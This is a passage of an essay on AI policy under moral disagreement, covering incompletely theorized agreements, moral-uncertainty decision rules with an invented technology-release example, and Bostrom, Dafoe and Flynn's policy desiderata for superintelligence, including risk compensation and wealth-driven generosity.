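In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. Researchers in the field seemed divided between those who worried about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worried about the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups set their disagreement aside when it looked unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem was urgent.

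They named four areas where they expected this to work. The first was norms for publishing AI research that could be misused, which some researchers would support to prevent crime and misinformation, and others because of the risks of developing advanced AI in the open. The second was protection against systems that manipulate what people see and believe. People concerned about the near term object to the power these systems give companies, while people concerned about the long term fear that one generation could use them to make its values permanent. The other two were limits on military AI, on which the groups had already worked together, and measures against AI-generated disinformation.

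Stix and Maas use examples from earlier technologies to argue that unity helps. Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and, they argue, missed a chance to shape policy. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to shared policy goals in the 1950s and 1960s, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Biologists agreed on standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point aren't enough to establish how much unity contributed, and the missile treaty also required two governments willing to sign it.

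The division that Stix and Maas describe is also only partly about values. They think the most important differences are practical, such as whether policies written now would still be relevant to later AI systems. A policy that both groups can support therefore has to do well under different forecasts and different standards, which is a harder test than the one that secret release fails.

### Vague, fragile or too weak

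Stix and Maas raise several objections to their own proposal. One is that people may agree on a phrase and mistake it for a policy. "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" is their example of a statement that commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests. They call such an agreement the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from discussing their principles and doesn't produce a policy either. They would tie every agreement to concrete action, which would expose some false agreements early. For example, two researchers might both favor "caution" in publishing AI models. But when they had to write the rule, one might want models published so that a few companies can't control them, and the other might want them withheld so that criminals can't use them.

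Vague agreements can be useful. A constitution can promise freedom of speech without defining it because courts will decide the cases later. A voluntary code of AI ethics usually has no court to interpret it, so its vague phrases tend to stay undefined.

An agreement without shared reasons may also break without warning, because parties who never examined why they agreed may not know which change in circumstances would divide them. If secret release began to earn more than open release, people who hold the income standard would switch sides, which might surprise their allies. Stix and Maas accept this and describe such agreements as stopgaps. They also see a risk in reaching one too early, since a longer conversation might have led both groups to prefer a different policy. They defend such agreements by arguing that AI policy was urgent and the underlying debates were unlikely to end soon,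 though they admit that others could contest both judgments. The parties could reduce the risk of a sudden break by writing down what would make each of them withdraw, but they would then have to discuss some of the reasons they had hoped to avoid.

Finally, the policies that everyone supports may be too modest to matter. Sen answers that we don't need a complete ranking of societies to address some of the world's worst problems, such as famine. People who differ over how much to spend on preventing catastrophes may likewise agree that some spending is justified. This is a good reply when the status quo is terrible by any reasonable standard, but it does little to help someone choose among three maximal policies.

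### What each added standard costs

An analyst may want a wide range so that as few people as possible can reject the result. But a ranking of two options holds only if one is at least as good as the other under every standard in the range, so each added standard can eliminate a ranking. In the invented example, the rankings soon disappear as standards are added.

| Standards in the range | Pairs ranked, out of six | Policies that nothing dominates |
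|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | Open release |
| Income, poverty | 4 | Open release, staged release |
| Income, poverty, future | 1 | Open release, staged release, moratorium |
| Those three and one that favors secret over open release | 0 | All four |

Adding a standard to the range can remove rankings, but it can create a new one only by breaking a tie. If two options are equally good under every standard already in the range, a new standard that favors one of them makes that option dominant.

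Agreement can become rare quickly as more standards are added. If each standard's ranking of two options were as random as a fair coin toss, two standards would agree half the time, three would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten would all agree once in 512 times. Real standards agree much more often, since death and hunger are bad under nearly all of them. But the obviously bad options have usually been removed before a choice reaches a minister, so the remaining options are likely to be the ones people disagree about.

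This gives the analyst a motive to drop awkward standards from the range, which only hides the disagreement. It is more honest to look for a better policy, and the partial ordering shows what to look for. Staged release already beats open release under the poverty and future standards. Under the income standard, it would match open release's 8.4 if its present income rose from 7 to 8.75. If engineers could stage the release in a way that lowered income by 1.25 points instead of 3, staged release would dominate open release without anyone having to change their values. Even when no such policy exists, standards that recommend different policies may agree on the direction in which a new danger should shift each policy.

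Dominance also does not account for the size of the differences between options. Staged release scores 3.4 points higher than open release under the poverty standard and 4.2 points higher under the future standard, but 1.4 points lower under the income standard. That one lower score leaves the pair unranked, as would a difference of only 0.01. Many people would call staged release the better choice on these numbers. To justify that, the analyst would have to assume that a point means the same thing under all three standards and decide how much each standard should count.

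## Weighting standards by how likely each is to be correct

Deciding how much each standard should count is easier for someone who thinks that one of them is correct but doesn't know which, because they can weight each standard by their credence that it is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they usually say "moral theories" where a policy analyst would say "standards". If the minister in the invented example has a credence of 0.5 in the income standard and 0.25 in each of the others, the standards get those weights.

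Ministers who are each certain of a different standard disagree without being uncertain. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, note that widespread disagreement is a common reason for being uncertain, since intelligent people who reason in good faith reach different conclusions, but a confident minister may still be unmoved by it. The approach also assumes that a correct standard exists. Someone who regards standards as preferences, like tastes in music, may doubt that the 0.5 is the probability of anything.

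In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people alive today worse off and, on balance, make future people better off. They don't know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's, and more climate research won't help them do so, but they still have to decide.

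Some philosophers think such doubts should make no difference. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that people should do what morality actually requires, however likely they think each moral view is to be correct. She reasons that if acting on one's own moral beliefs were enough, people who hold a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, which she thinks they are not. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't help the members of the government decide how to vote.

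### Following the most probable standard

The simplest rule is to choose the policy that ranks first under the standard with the highest credence. Under this rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, the minister chooses open release. The minister never has to compare a point under the income standard with a point under the future standard, because only one standard affects the choice.

The rule's answer depends on how the minister counts standards. Suppose the minister realizes that the income standard has three versions, with weights of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 on income, and divides its credence of 0.5 equally among them. Each version now has a credence of about 0.17, so the poverty and future standards tie for the highest credence at 0.25. The rule no longer supports open release, although the minister is as confident as before that open release is best. A variant called My Favourite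 Option avoids this by choosing the policy most likely to be best, which is still open release.

Both rules ignore how much is at stake. Barrett and Schmidt imagine someone with 60 percent credence in consequentialism, on which only results matter, and 40 percent in a theory on which killing is very wrong even when it does some good. If killing would have slightly better results than not killing, both rules favor killing. Most people would think a 40 percent chance of doing something terrible outweighs a 60 percent chance of doing slightly too little good.

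A defender can reply that nobody has shown how to compare "terrible" under one theory with "slightly" under another. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson made this reply in 2014, when he and Olle Torpman defended the rule. His later paper, *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022), presents an objection that needs no such comparison. It involves someone who divides their credence evenly between theories A and B and is about to read an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. They will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 under the newly favored theory and 1 under the other.

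Following the favorite means taking the risky option whichever way the argument goes. If A is correct, the argument favors A with probability 0.6, so the expected value of this plan is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The calculation is the same if B is correct. Always taking the safe option would be worth 4 in either case. The rule therefore commits a person to a plan that is worse under every theory they take seriously. They could avoid this by fixing a plan in advance and sticking to it, but Gustafsson, who now rejects the rule, objects that they would then be ignoring the new argument.

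### Averaging across standards

MacAskill and colleagues instead defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness as the default rule. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. The minister multiplies each policy's score under each standard by the credence in that standard, adds up the results for each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest total.

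| Policy | Income (0.5 × score) | Poverty (0.25 × score) | Future (0.25 × score) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release now | 4.20 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Secret release now | 3.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 4.80 |
| Staged release with a public dividend | 3.50 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 6.98 |
| Moratorium | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.05 | 3.25 |

Staged release ranks first even though the minister thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that it is the best policy. It does fairly well under every standard, whereas each of its main rivals does badly under at least one. Philosophers call this kind of choice moral hedging.

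The minister doesn't need exact credences. Staged release ranks first until credence in the income standard reaches about 73 percent, if the poverty and future standards split the rest equally. A moratorium ranks first only if credence in the future standard reaches about 74 percent, with the rest split equally between the other two.

In this example, averaging the standards produces another standard of the same kind. Averaging the three sets of weights by the minister's credences gives 0.475 to present income, 0.25 to the gains of the poorest and 0.275 to the safety of later generations. This is a single point on the map of weights, in the area where staged release ranks first. A colleague who is certain of the income standard has no more reason to accept this average than the poverty standard.

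The rule also needs numbers to average, and some theories don't supply them. A theory may rank options without providing a measure of how much better one is than another, or it may leave some pairs unranked. MacAskill and colleagues use other methods for those cases, including ones modeled on voting.

### The exchange rate between standards

All three standards in the example have scores from 0 to 10, but only because the analyst made each set of weights sum to 1. If the analyst multiplied every score under the future standard by 10, that standard's ranking of the policies and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would stay the same, so people who hold it would have no reason to object. But the averages across standards would change enough for a moratorium to overtake staged release, by 21.7 to 21.15.

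If k is the multiplier, staged release gets 5.4 + 1.575k and a moratorium gets 1.2 + 2.05k. The two are equal when 4.2 = 0.475k, so the moratorium scores highest once k exceeds about 8.8. If the income standard's scores were instead multiplied by more than about 2.7, open release would score highest. The same credences can therefore support any of the three undominated policies, depending on how the standards' scores are scaled against each other, which none of the standards specifies.

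Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, illustrate it with two ways of valuing a population. Under the Total View, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being, and under the Average View it is the average. One population has 4 people with 50 units of well-being each, and another has 16 people with 25 each. The Total View favors the second by 400 to 200, and the Average View favors the first by 50 to 25. Someone with equal credence in both views who averages these numbers will prefer the second population. But the Average View's values could equally well be 50 million and 25 million, and then the same person would strongly prefer the first.

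Barry and Tomlin point out in *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law* that the comparison between moral views takes place within one person. Someone torn between two views may have a sense of how much is at stake under each, even if neither view provides a way to convert its stakes into the other's. That helps an individual somewhat, but a cabinet is made up of several people, so it can't rely on one person's sense of the stakes.

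### When a high-stakes standard takes over

Once analysts agree on an exchange rate, a standard they consider unlikely to be correct can still determine how options rank. Greaves and Ord consider a person who has some credence in the Total View, however small, and the rest in a range of rival views. They argue that when enough people might exist in the future, this person's expected values will rank certain important options as the Total View does, even if most of the rivals favor the opposite choice. They show this for adding one extra person, for benefiting people alive now at some added risk of human extinction, and for sacrificing present well-being to settle other planets.

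In the second case, someone has 99 percent credence in a person-affecting standard, which counts only people who already exist, and 1 percent in the Total View. A unit of well-being for an existing person has the same value under both. A policy would give each of the 8 billion people alive today a net gain of one unit, but would add a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. Extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives worth 50 units each.

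The policy benefits existing people by 8 billion units under both views. Under the Total View, there is also an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 trillion × 50 = 5 trillion units. At a credence of 1 percent in the Total View, the weighted loss is 50 billion units, far more than the benefit, so the policy fails. It would fail at any credence above 0.16 percent, and doubling the number of possible future people would halve that threshold.

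Greaves and Ord think it at least very plausible that real populations are large enough for this to happen, although that depends partly on the exchange rate. They have some sympathy with readers who take the result as a reason to reject the averaging rule.

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a very improbable theory controls a decision because so much is at stake under that theory. This can happen without huge numbers. Barry and Tomlin imagine a woman who is 99.9 percent sure that abortion is permissible and 0.1 percent sure that it is seriously wrong. The first view permits both of her options, so it gives her no reason for abortion that could offset the small risk, and the averaging rule ranks abortion as the worse option. They think the rule goes wrong by judging options one at a time, since people who favor abortion rights value having the choice. They therefore propose evaluating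 whole sets of permitted options.

A doubtful standard could decide the result even if an analyst gives it a credence of only 0.001. This limits how far credences can replace rules for admitting standards to the range.

### Attempts to fix the exchange rate

One way to set the rate is to find something on which two standards agree and give it the same value under both. The calculation about extinction used the well-being of existing people. This method works less well when there are several things whose value could be equalized. In the invented example, the analyst could give a point of present income the same value under all three standards, which would multiply the future standard's scores by 8 and the poverty standard's by 4. Giving a point of safety the same value instead would divide the future standard's scores by 8 and leave the others unchanged. Staged release happens to score highest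 both times, but relative to the income standard, the future standard counts 64 times as much in the first calculation as in the second.

Another method gives the scores under every standard the same spread. The analyst can rescale them so that the worst available policy gets 0 and the best gets 1 under each standard, or equalize their variance, a measure of how far scores lie from their mean. This prevents any standard from dominating the result just because its numbers are larger. With the minister's credences, the 0-to-1 rescaling gives staged release 0.83 and open release 0.60.

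Now suppose a court rules out the moratorium, which was in last place.

| Policies available | Average for open release | Average for staged release |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| All except a moratorium | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Open release now wins, although nobody has learned anything new about it or about staged release. Under the income standard, the 1.4-point difference between them was once a small part of the range and is now all of it. Equalizing the variance leads to the same reversal.

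Measuring the spread over every possible policy would prevent such reversals, but Gustafsson objects that some theories have no best possible option. Under the Total View, for example, there could always be more happy people. He also shows that if these methods use only the available options, they have the same problem as following the most probable theory.

A third proposal is that all moral theories measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that this only moves the arbitrary choice to how a person divides their credence between versions of the same theory. One version of utilitarianism would hold that everything matters twice as much as another version does, and no argument for utilitarianism favors either.

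Gustafsson concludes that the averaging rule may be the best available, even if the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary. Someone who always uses the same rate will never follow a plan that is worse under every theory. If a government used the rule, the rate would be a convention, like Harberger's practice of counting everyone's dollars equally, and people who lose because of it could fairly ask who chose it.

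### Parliaments and bargains

Bostrom (2009) suggested treating the decision as if a parliament were making it. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted it was somewhat under-determined. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, made it more definite by choosing a voting rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This rule makes every delegate's vote worth bargaining for, whereas under ordinary majority voting 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49.

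In the example, the income standard has 50 delegates and the others have 25 each. If the delegates all voted for their first choices, open release would have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and staged release and a moratorium would have 25 percent each.

| Standard | Expected score if everyone votes for a first choice | Score of staged release | Gain from agreeing on staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
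| Income | 6.25 | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| Poverty | 4.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Future | 4.675 | 6.3 | 1.625 |

All the delegates do better by agreeing on staged release, the only one of the four policies that improves on the lottery under every standard.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining. For each option, the analyst takes the gain under each standard compared with what happens if there is no deal, raises it to the power of the credence in that standard, and multiplies the results. The option with the highest product wins. If no deal means the lottery, staged release gets

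0.75^0.5 × 3.0^0.25 × 1.625^0.25 ≈ 1.29,

and none of the other three policies qualifies, because each would leave at least one standard worse off than the lottery.

The exchange rate no longer matters. Multiplying the future standard's scores by 10 multiplies every gain under it by 10, so all the products rise in the same proportion and keep their order.

The outcome depends heavily, though, on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. If the technology would then stay unreleased, any release would be worse by the future standard than no deal. Its delegates would refuse every offer, and the moratorium would stand even though that standard has a credence of only 0.25. The outcome can also depend on whether delegates bargain over each decision separately or over all the decisions a person expects to face. They can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another only if they negotiate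 both together, but working out a lifetime of choices at once isn't practical.

In an earlier version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism but tentatively preferred averaging. In the published version, they leave open whether bargaining is better than averaging with an exchange rate based on the spread of each theory's scores.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory's representative receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and the representatives then bargain. This suits a budget, and it resembles the idea of reserving small shares for widely held values. It is harder to apply to the new technology, because the government can't release a fraction of it.

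### Whose credences a government should use

So far the credences have been those of one minister. Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways to apply the approach to a government. The first is to address one uncertain person at a time and show what each should want the government to do, given that person's own credences. The second is to use the credences a rational person could hold, which probably cover a wide range but leave little room for a deeply racist view. The third is to treat the society as a single agent and build its credences from those of its members.

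The first method gives different ministers different answers. The second requires someone to decide which credences are rational, and people will dispute that decision much as they dispute which standards to include. The third requires a choice of whose beliefs to combine and how. If three ministers are each certain of a different standard, their average credence in each standard is one third, and staged release comes out well ahead. But no minister holds those average credences, and each is sure they are wrong. Staged release might still be a fair compromise, but the argument for it would then depend on fairness rather than anyone's uncertainty.

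Ordinary voting doesn't solve this either. Barry and Tomlin consider a legislature in which 51 percent of the members think it 51 percent likely that the state may permissibly punish some conduct, and the rest are certain that it may not. If members vote for whatever seems more likely than not, the law passes even though their average credence that the punishment is permissible is only 26 percent. Barry and Tomlin see this as a good reason not to decide what to criminalize by following the majority's favorite theory.

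Barry and Tomlin also argue that a government needs stronger grounds for action than an individual does. A woman who thinks abortion might be a serious wrong may reasonably decide against having one. A legislature that criminalized abortion because of the same doubts would be threatening other people with punishment for something that may be entirely permissible, which would itself be a grave wrong. They conclude that legislators should be very wary of criminalizing abortion, even if moral risk would lead them to avoid it in their own lives.

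Barrett and Schmidt ask whether moral uncertainty supports a general limit on coercion, under which a government may enforce only laws it can justify to every reasonable person. They find considerable support for this limit. When reasonable people think a law would be terrible, there is a significant chance they are right. Many plausible theories also contain a presumption against coercion, and none contains one in favor of it.

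They still reject it as an absolute rule, because reasonable people disagree about whether animals, foreigners and far-future people matter, and their numbers are enormous. They argue that someone with only a 5 percent credence that factory farming is wrong should regard it as disastrous in expectation, since it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. A government might therefore be right to tax meat over the objections of people who think animals have no moral status. The Total View dominates through the same arithmetic, so anyone who distrusts the arithmetic there should be cautious about it here.

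Barrett and Schmidt ultimately treat justifiability to all as a weighty consideration that high stakes can override. It counts for more when more people object and when their objections are stronger. In the invented example, this consideration favors staged release, which never scores below 6.3, whereas a moratorium scores 1.2 under the income standard and 2.4 under the poverty standard. A minister who used an exchange rate of 9 or 10 and found the moratorium narrowly ahead would still have good reason to stage the release.

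## Finding the direction in which every standard moves

People who disagree about a policy, or about how much each standard should count, may still agree on how a new fact should change the policy. Suppose one minister wants a month of safety testing before the government releases the new technology, and another wants five years. If researchers discover a new danger, both can accept that it calls for more testing without changing their minds about how much safety is worth.

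Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn built their directional analysis of superintelligence on this idea. Their paper assumes that superintelligence could arrive this century and examines what would follow. An abstract under an earlier title, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, describes the aim as finding considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy. The first version dates from 2016, a 2018 revision introduced the name "vector field", and the paper appeared in 2020 in a collection edited by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao.

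### A rule for adjusting any starting point

Bostrom and colleagues explain the method with economic equality. If X is the emphasis you think governments should give to equality today, then f_Y(X) is the emphasis you should want them to give it in some special circumstances Y. You supply X, and the analyst tries to work out f_Y. The function might add the same amount to everyone's X, or it might be more complicated, for example if some kinds of inequality stopped mattering and others began to matter more.

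The invented example can show what a simple f looks like. Suppose the government has to decide how many months to test the technology before releasing it. Each month costs 0.1 points of present income. Testing becomes less useful as it goes on, so after t months, one more month adds only 0.8/t points of safety. The government should stop when the weighted gain from another month has fallen to its weighted cost:

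weight on safety × 0.8/t = weight on income × 0.1,

which gives t = 8 × (weight on safety ÷ weight on income). Now suppose a new danger doubles the safety that each month of testing adds.

| Standard | Best length of testing before | Best length of testing after |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 month | 2 months |
| Poverty | 4 months | 8 months |
| Future | 64 months | 128 months |

Here f_Y(X) = 2X. However much testing you wanted before, you should now want twice as much, whichever set of weights on the map you use. If the ministers had compromised on the average of the three answers, 23 months, they could double it to 46 without debating the weights again. But the gap between the income and future standards also doubles, from 63 months to 126, so the ministers would be no closer to agreement.

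A vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, as a wind map does. Here each point is a normative standard, and its arrow shows which way, and how far, policy should shift for someone who holds that standard. The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had different implications for every ideology, Bostrom and colleagues write, the function f that assigns the arrows would be "nothing more than a lookup table", with a separate entry for each ideology. The analyst would then have to go back to using one standard or working through several.

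Ben Pace, in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, took this to mean that the paper makes sense only if facts matter separately from values, and found it funny that anyone needed to write that down. A commenter replied that facts have to matter in "a shared way". The commenter is right to add this stronger condition, because facts matter even if f is a lookup table. Suppose the new technology replaces most jobs. Someone who cares about what people can buy might want it sooner, while someone who cares about the dignity of work might want it later. Both are responding to the same fact, but no simple f describes both responses.

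### Twelve directions for superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues imagine cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including scientific research. They identify ways such a world would differ from ordinary times and derive twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, that would deserve more emphasis than usual.

| Group | Special circumstance | What deserves more emphasis |
|---|---|---|
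| Efficiency | Wealth, health and lifespans could improve enormously | Reaching safe superintelligence eventually, and soon enough for people alive now to benefit |
| Efficiency | AI might destroy humanity | Safety techniques and cautious development |
| Efficiency | Countries or companies might fail to cooperate, with catastrophic results | The ability to take drastic stabilizing measures if nothing else would prevent catastrophe |
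| Efficiency | Change would be very fast | Avoiding chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Everyone would be exposed to the risk | A share of the benefits for everyone |
| Allocation | The world could become extremely rich | A small share of resources for each of many different values |
| Allocation | Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands, and nobody knows who would gain | Continuity, including social safety nets |
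| Population | Digital minds might be able to suffer | Preventing their mistreatment |
| Population | Digital minds could be copied quickly | Coordinated rules for creating new beings |
| Process | The problems would be unfamiliar, deep and technical | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles |
| Process | Events could outrun treaties | Fast, decisive government, or the ability to slow AI down |
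| Process | AI could undermine existing norms | The ability to adapt norms and laws |

Some of these directions appeal to self-interest as much as to morality. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling nobody's. So as long as nobody knows who will build superintelligence, a selfish person has a reason to support a scheme that spreads both wealth and power, as a form of insurance.

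The population group contains the least familiar problems. A digital mind that can vote and copy itself can manufacture votes. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. The process group includes a similar threat to consent. If an AI could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, a person's agreement would be poor evidence that the deal was fair, so the law might have to require an AI adviser on the person's side.

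Pace thought the details of AI mattered most for efficiency and population, and expected the points about allocation and process to apply to any technological revolution.

### How extreme wealth makes a little concern enough

The argument from wealth concerns values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, such as a guaranteed income for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues use a world population of 7.6 billion, so an income of $40,000 each would cost $304 trillion a year. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. The scheme would have cost between two and four times world output that year.

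For the same scheme to take only 5 percent of output, output would have to reach

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $6,080 trillion,

which is roughly 50 to 75 times the 2017 figure, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled about every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take around 210 years. Robin Hanson, an economist, thinks output could double every year, or even every month, once machines match human intelligence.

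People who disagree about a basic income today should all favor it more in such a world. It would pay far more than it could now, take a smaller share of output, and do less damage if people stopped working. The same reasoning applies to foreign aid. If a state were so rich that 0.1 percent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it would matter enormously that it gave 0.1 percent rather than nothing, but going from 0.1 to 10 percent might matter much less. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small positive number. They conclude that more altruism is worth encouraging today, but that in an extremely rich world the priority would be to keep it from falling to zero.

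Their other example is a planner who cares mostly about what human consumers want and a little about animals. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ending factory farming would raise each person's food costs by $500 a year, and that the planner judges a cost by the percentage of income it takes.

| Largest share of income the planner would give up to end factory farming | Income per person at which the planner ends it |
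|---|---|
| 5 percent | $10,000 |
| 0.5 percent | $100,000 |
| 0.05 percent | $1 million |
| Nothing | Never |

A planner who cares a hundredth as much about animals waits until people are a hundred times richer before acting, and only a planner who doesn't care about animals at all never acts.

Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of Liao's collection, reads the superintelligent future as a "philosophical fable", useful in the way that stories about a state of nature once were for political philosophy. He also observes that ordinary economic growth, too, arguably changes what rich countries owe to poor ones. This makes the circumstances look less special than the paper suggests, but it also lets people compare the argument with growth that has already happened.

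### What growth has done for farm animals

Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed that harm to animals first rises as an economy grows and then falls. Chicken farming fits the first half of that curve. According to Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer?* (2026), it starts to industrialize when average incomes reach about $1,000, and by $10,000 the vast majority of chickens live in battery cages. The invented planner faced a fixed cost of $500, but the cost of giving up factory farming rises with income because people eat more meat as they get richer. In South Korea, for example, meat supply per person grew tenfold between 1961 and 2000.

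The evidence for the second half is patchier. Between 70 and 90 percent of people say that farm animals suffer and that their welfare matters, and the share is roughly the same in Sudan as in Singapore. But willingness to pay for it grows with income, as we would expect from the argument from wealth. In European surveys, 42 percent of the poorest fifth would pay more for higher-welfare products, compared with 72 percent of the richest fifth. Cage-free housing, which adds a cent or two to the cost of an egg, now covers 45 percent of American hens and 82 percent of British ones.

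But Works in Progress also reports that the average German diet required slaughtering about twenty animals in 2022, up from ten in 1980. Germans were eating a fifth less meat, but they had switched from larger animals to chicken and farmed fish. Japan, South Korea and the United States are as rich as countries where conditions have improved, yet their meat consumption is still rising and their reforms are weaker. Faunalytics' research summary *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* reports little evidence that rising income improves the treatment of animals, except possibly pets. Rich countries with more equal incomes had stricter rules protecting animals, but American states did not show the same pattern.

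This evidence suggests that wealth can make kind policies cheap without anyone enacting them. It doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what a planner with some concern for animals would choose at incomes far above today's. Bostrom and colleagues limit the argument to values that have a little support, face no direct opposition and lose out only because resources are scarce. A ban on factory farming doesn't clearly meet these conditions, since some people, whatever their income, would resent the government telling them what to eat. Advanced technology might remove that conflict by producing meat without animals, but the only cultivated meat now in supermarkets is 3 percent chicken cells and costs more than $20 a pound.

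### Values that more wealth never satisfies

Under some standards, more resources always matter. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls an ethical view unbounded if attainable value has no upper limit. The Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, is an example. If each unit of resources supports the same number of happy lives, a state that gives 10 percent of its wealth to supporting such lives does a hundred times as much good as one that gives 0.1 percent.

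The difference could be vast. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy, free lives, and argues that it might still miss most of the available value. If humanity never left the solar system, the future might hold less than a billionth of the value of a galaxy full of flourishing lives. Someone who holds the Total View would still prefer that a rich state give a little rather than nothing, so the standards still agree on the direction, but that person would reject the claim that a little is nearly enough.

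Standards that agree today might also diverge under extreme wealth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people with different values now agree on goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people would spend the rest on what they value for its own sake. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, the best life might be undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what you want might see little good in that life, because a person in that state would want almost nothing. Standards that all move in the same direction when output grows tenfold may therefore disagree when it grows a millionfold, so an analyst who claims a shared direction should specify how much growth the claim assumes.

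### A share for everyone exposed to the risk

The argument from imposed risk would apply even if superintelligence made the world only moderately richer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence and it destroys humanity, she dies too, although nobody asked her about the risk. Fairness normally requires people who endanger others to compensate them. A trucking company can pay after an accident, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Any compensation therefore has to come as a share of the benefits if things go well.

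They suggest generalizing this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where nobody could fully compensate them for the harm itself. They caution that many experiments endanger some strangers and benefit others, so a government that charged innovators for the danger without rewarding the benefits could create worse incentives than one that did neither.

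The girl's share should be "commensurate" with her risk, which leaves the amount open. A rough calculation can use the American value of a statistical life, about $11 million. The payment for a 1-in-1,000 chance of death would then be $11,000 per person, or $88 trillion for 8 billion people, slightly more than the world produced in 2017. The figure is crude, partly because officials derive the $11 million from much smaller risks. It also applies an American value to everyone. Basing the payment on what the girl's family would pay for safety would give her far less, only because they are poor.

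Bostrom and colleagues claim this direction only for standards that include fairness. The standard "prefer whatever raises total income most" does not include fairness, so it gives no reason to compensate the girl. People who believe that inventors own what they make could still agree to compensate her, because they usually also believe that nobody may endanger strangers without their consent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, reach a similar conclusion, mostly on other grounds. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where people are born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. They mention imposed risk only as a possible further ground. They answer the objection that inventors have a special right to the rewards by saying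 that inventors can be owed more than others as long as everyone is owed something. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits, also appeals to the risk that humanity will have borne.

These arguments support change in the same direction, but different amounts of it. The claim based on human rights ends once people's basic needs are met, whereas the one based on luck lasts as long as birthplace affects people's prospects. The argument from beneficence, in its modest form, holds that people must do something extremely good when it requires little sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh measure that sacrifice relative to the gain, so even an expensive project can count as a small sacrifice if it helps billions of people. Other philosophers think the absolute sacrifice always matters, and they would ask less of a company that had spent heavily to build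 its technology.

Compensation also does not replace consent. Someone might refuse a 1-in-1,000 risk of human extinction at any price. They could agree that builders of superintelligence owe everyone a share and still think that nobody should build it.

### When every standard shifts and the choice stays the same

The four policies in the invented example show that a shared direction can settle little. Suppose researchers discover that releasing the technology all at once, whether openly or secretly, could cause accidents far worse than the analyst had considered. The analyst extends the safety scale below zero and lowers the safety score of both immediate releases from 1 to -9. The scores for staged release and a moratorium don't change.

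| Standard | Open release before | Open release after | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Poverty | 4.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Future | 2.1 | -5.9 | 6.3 |

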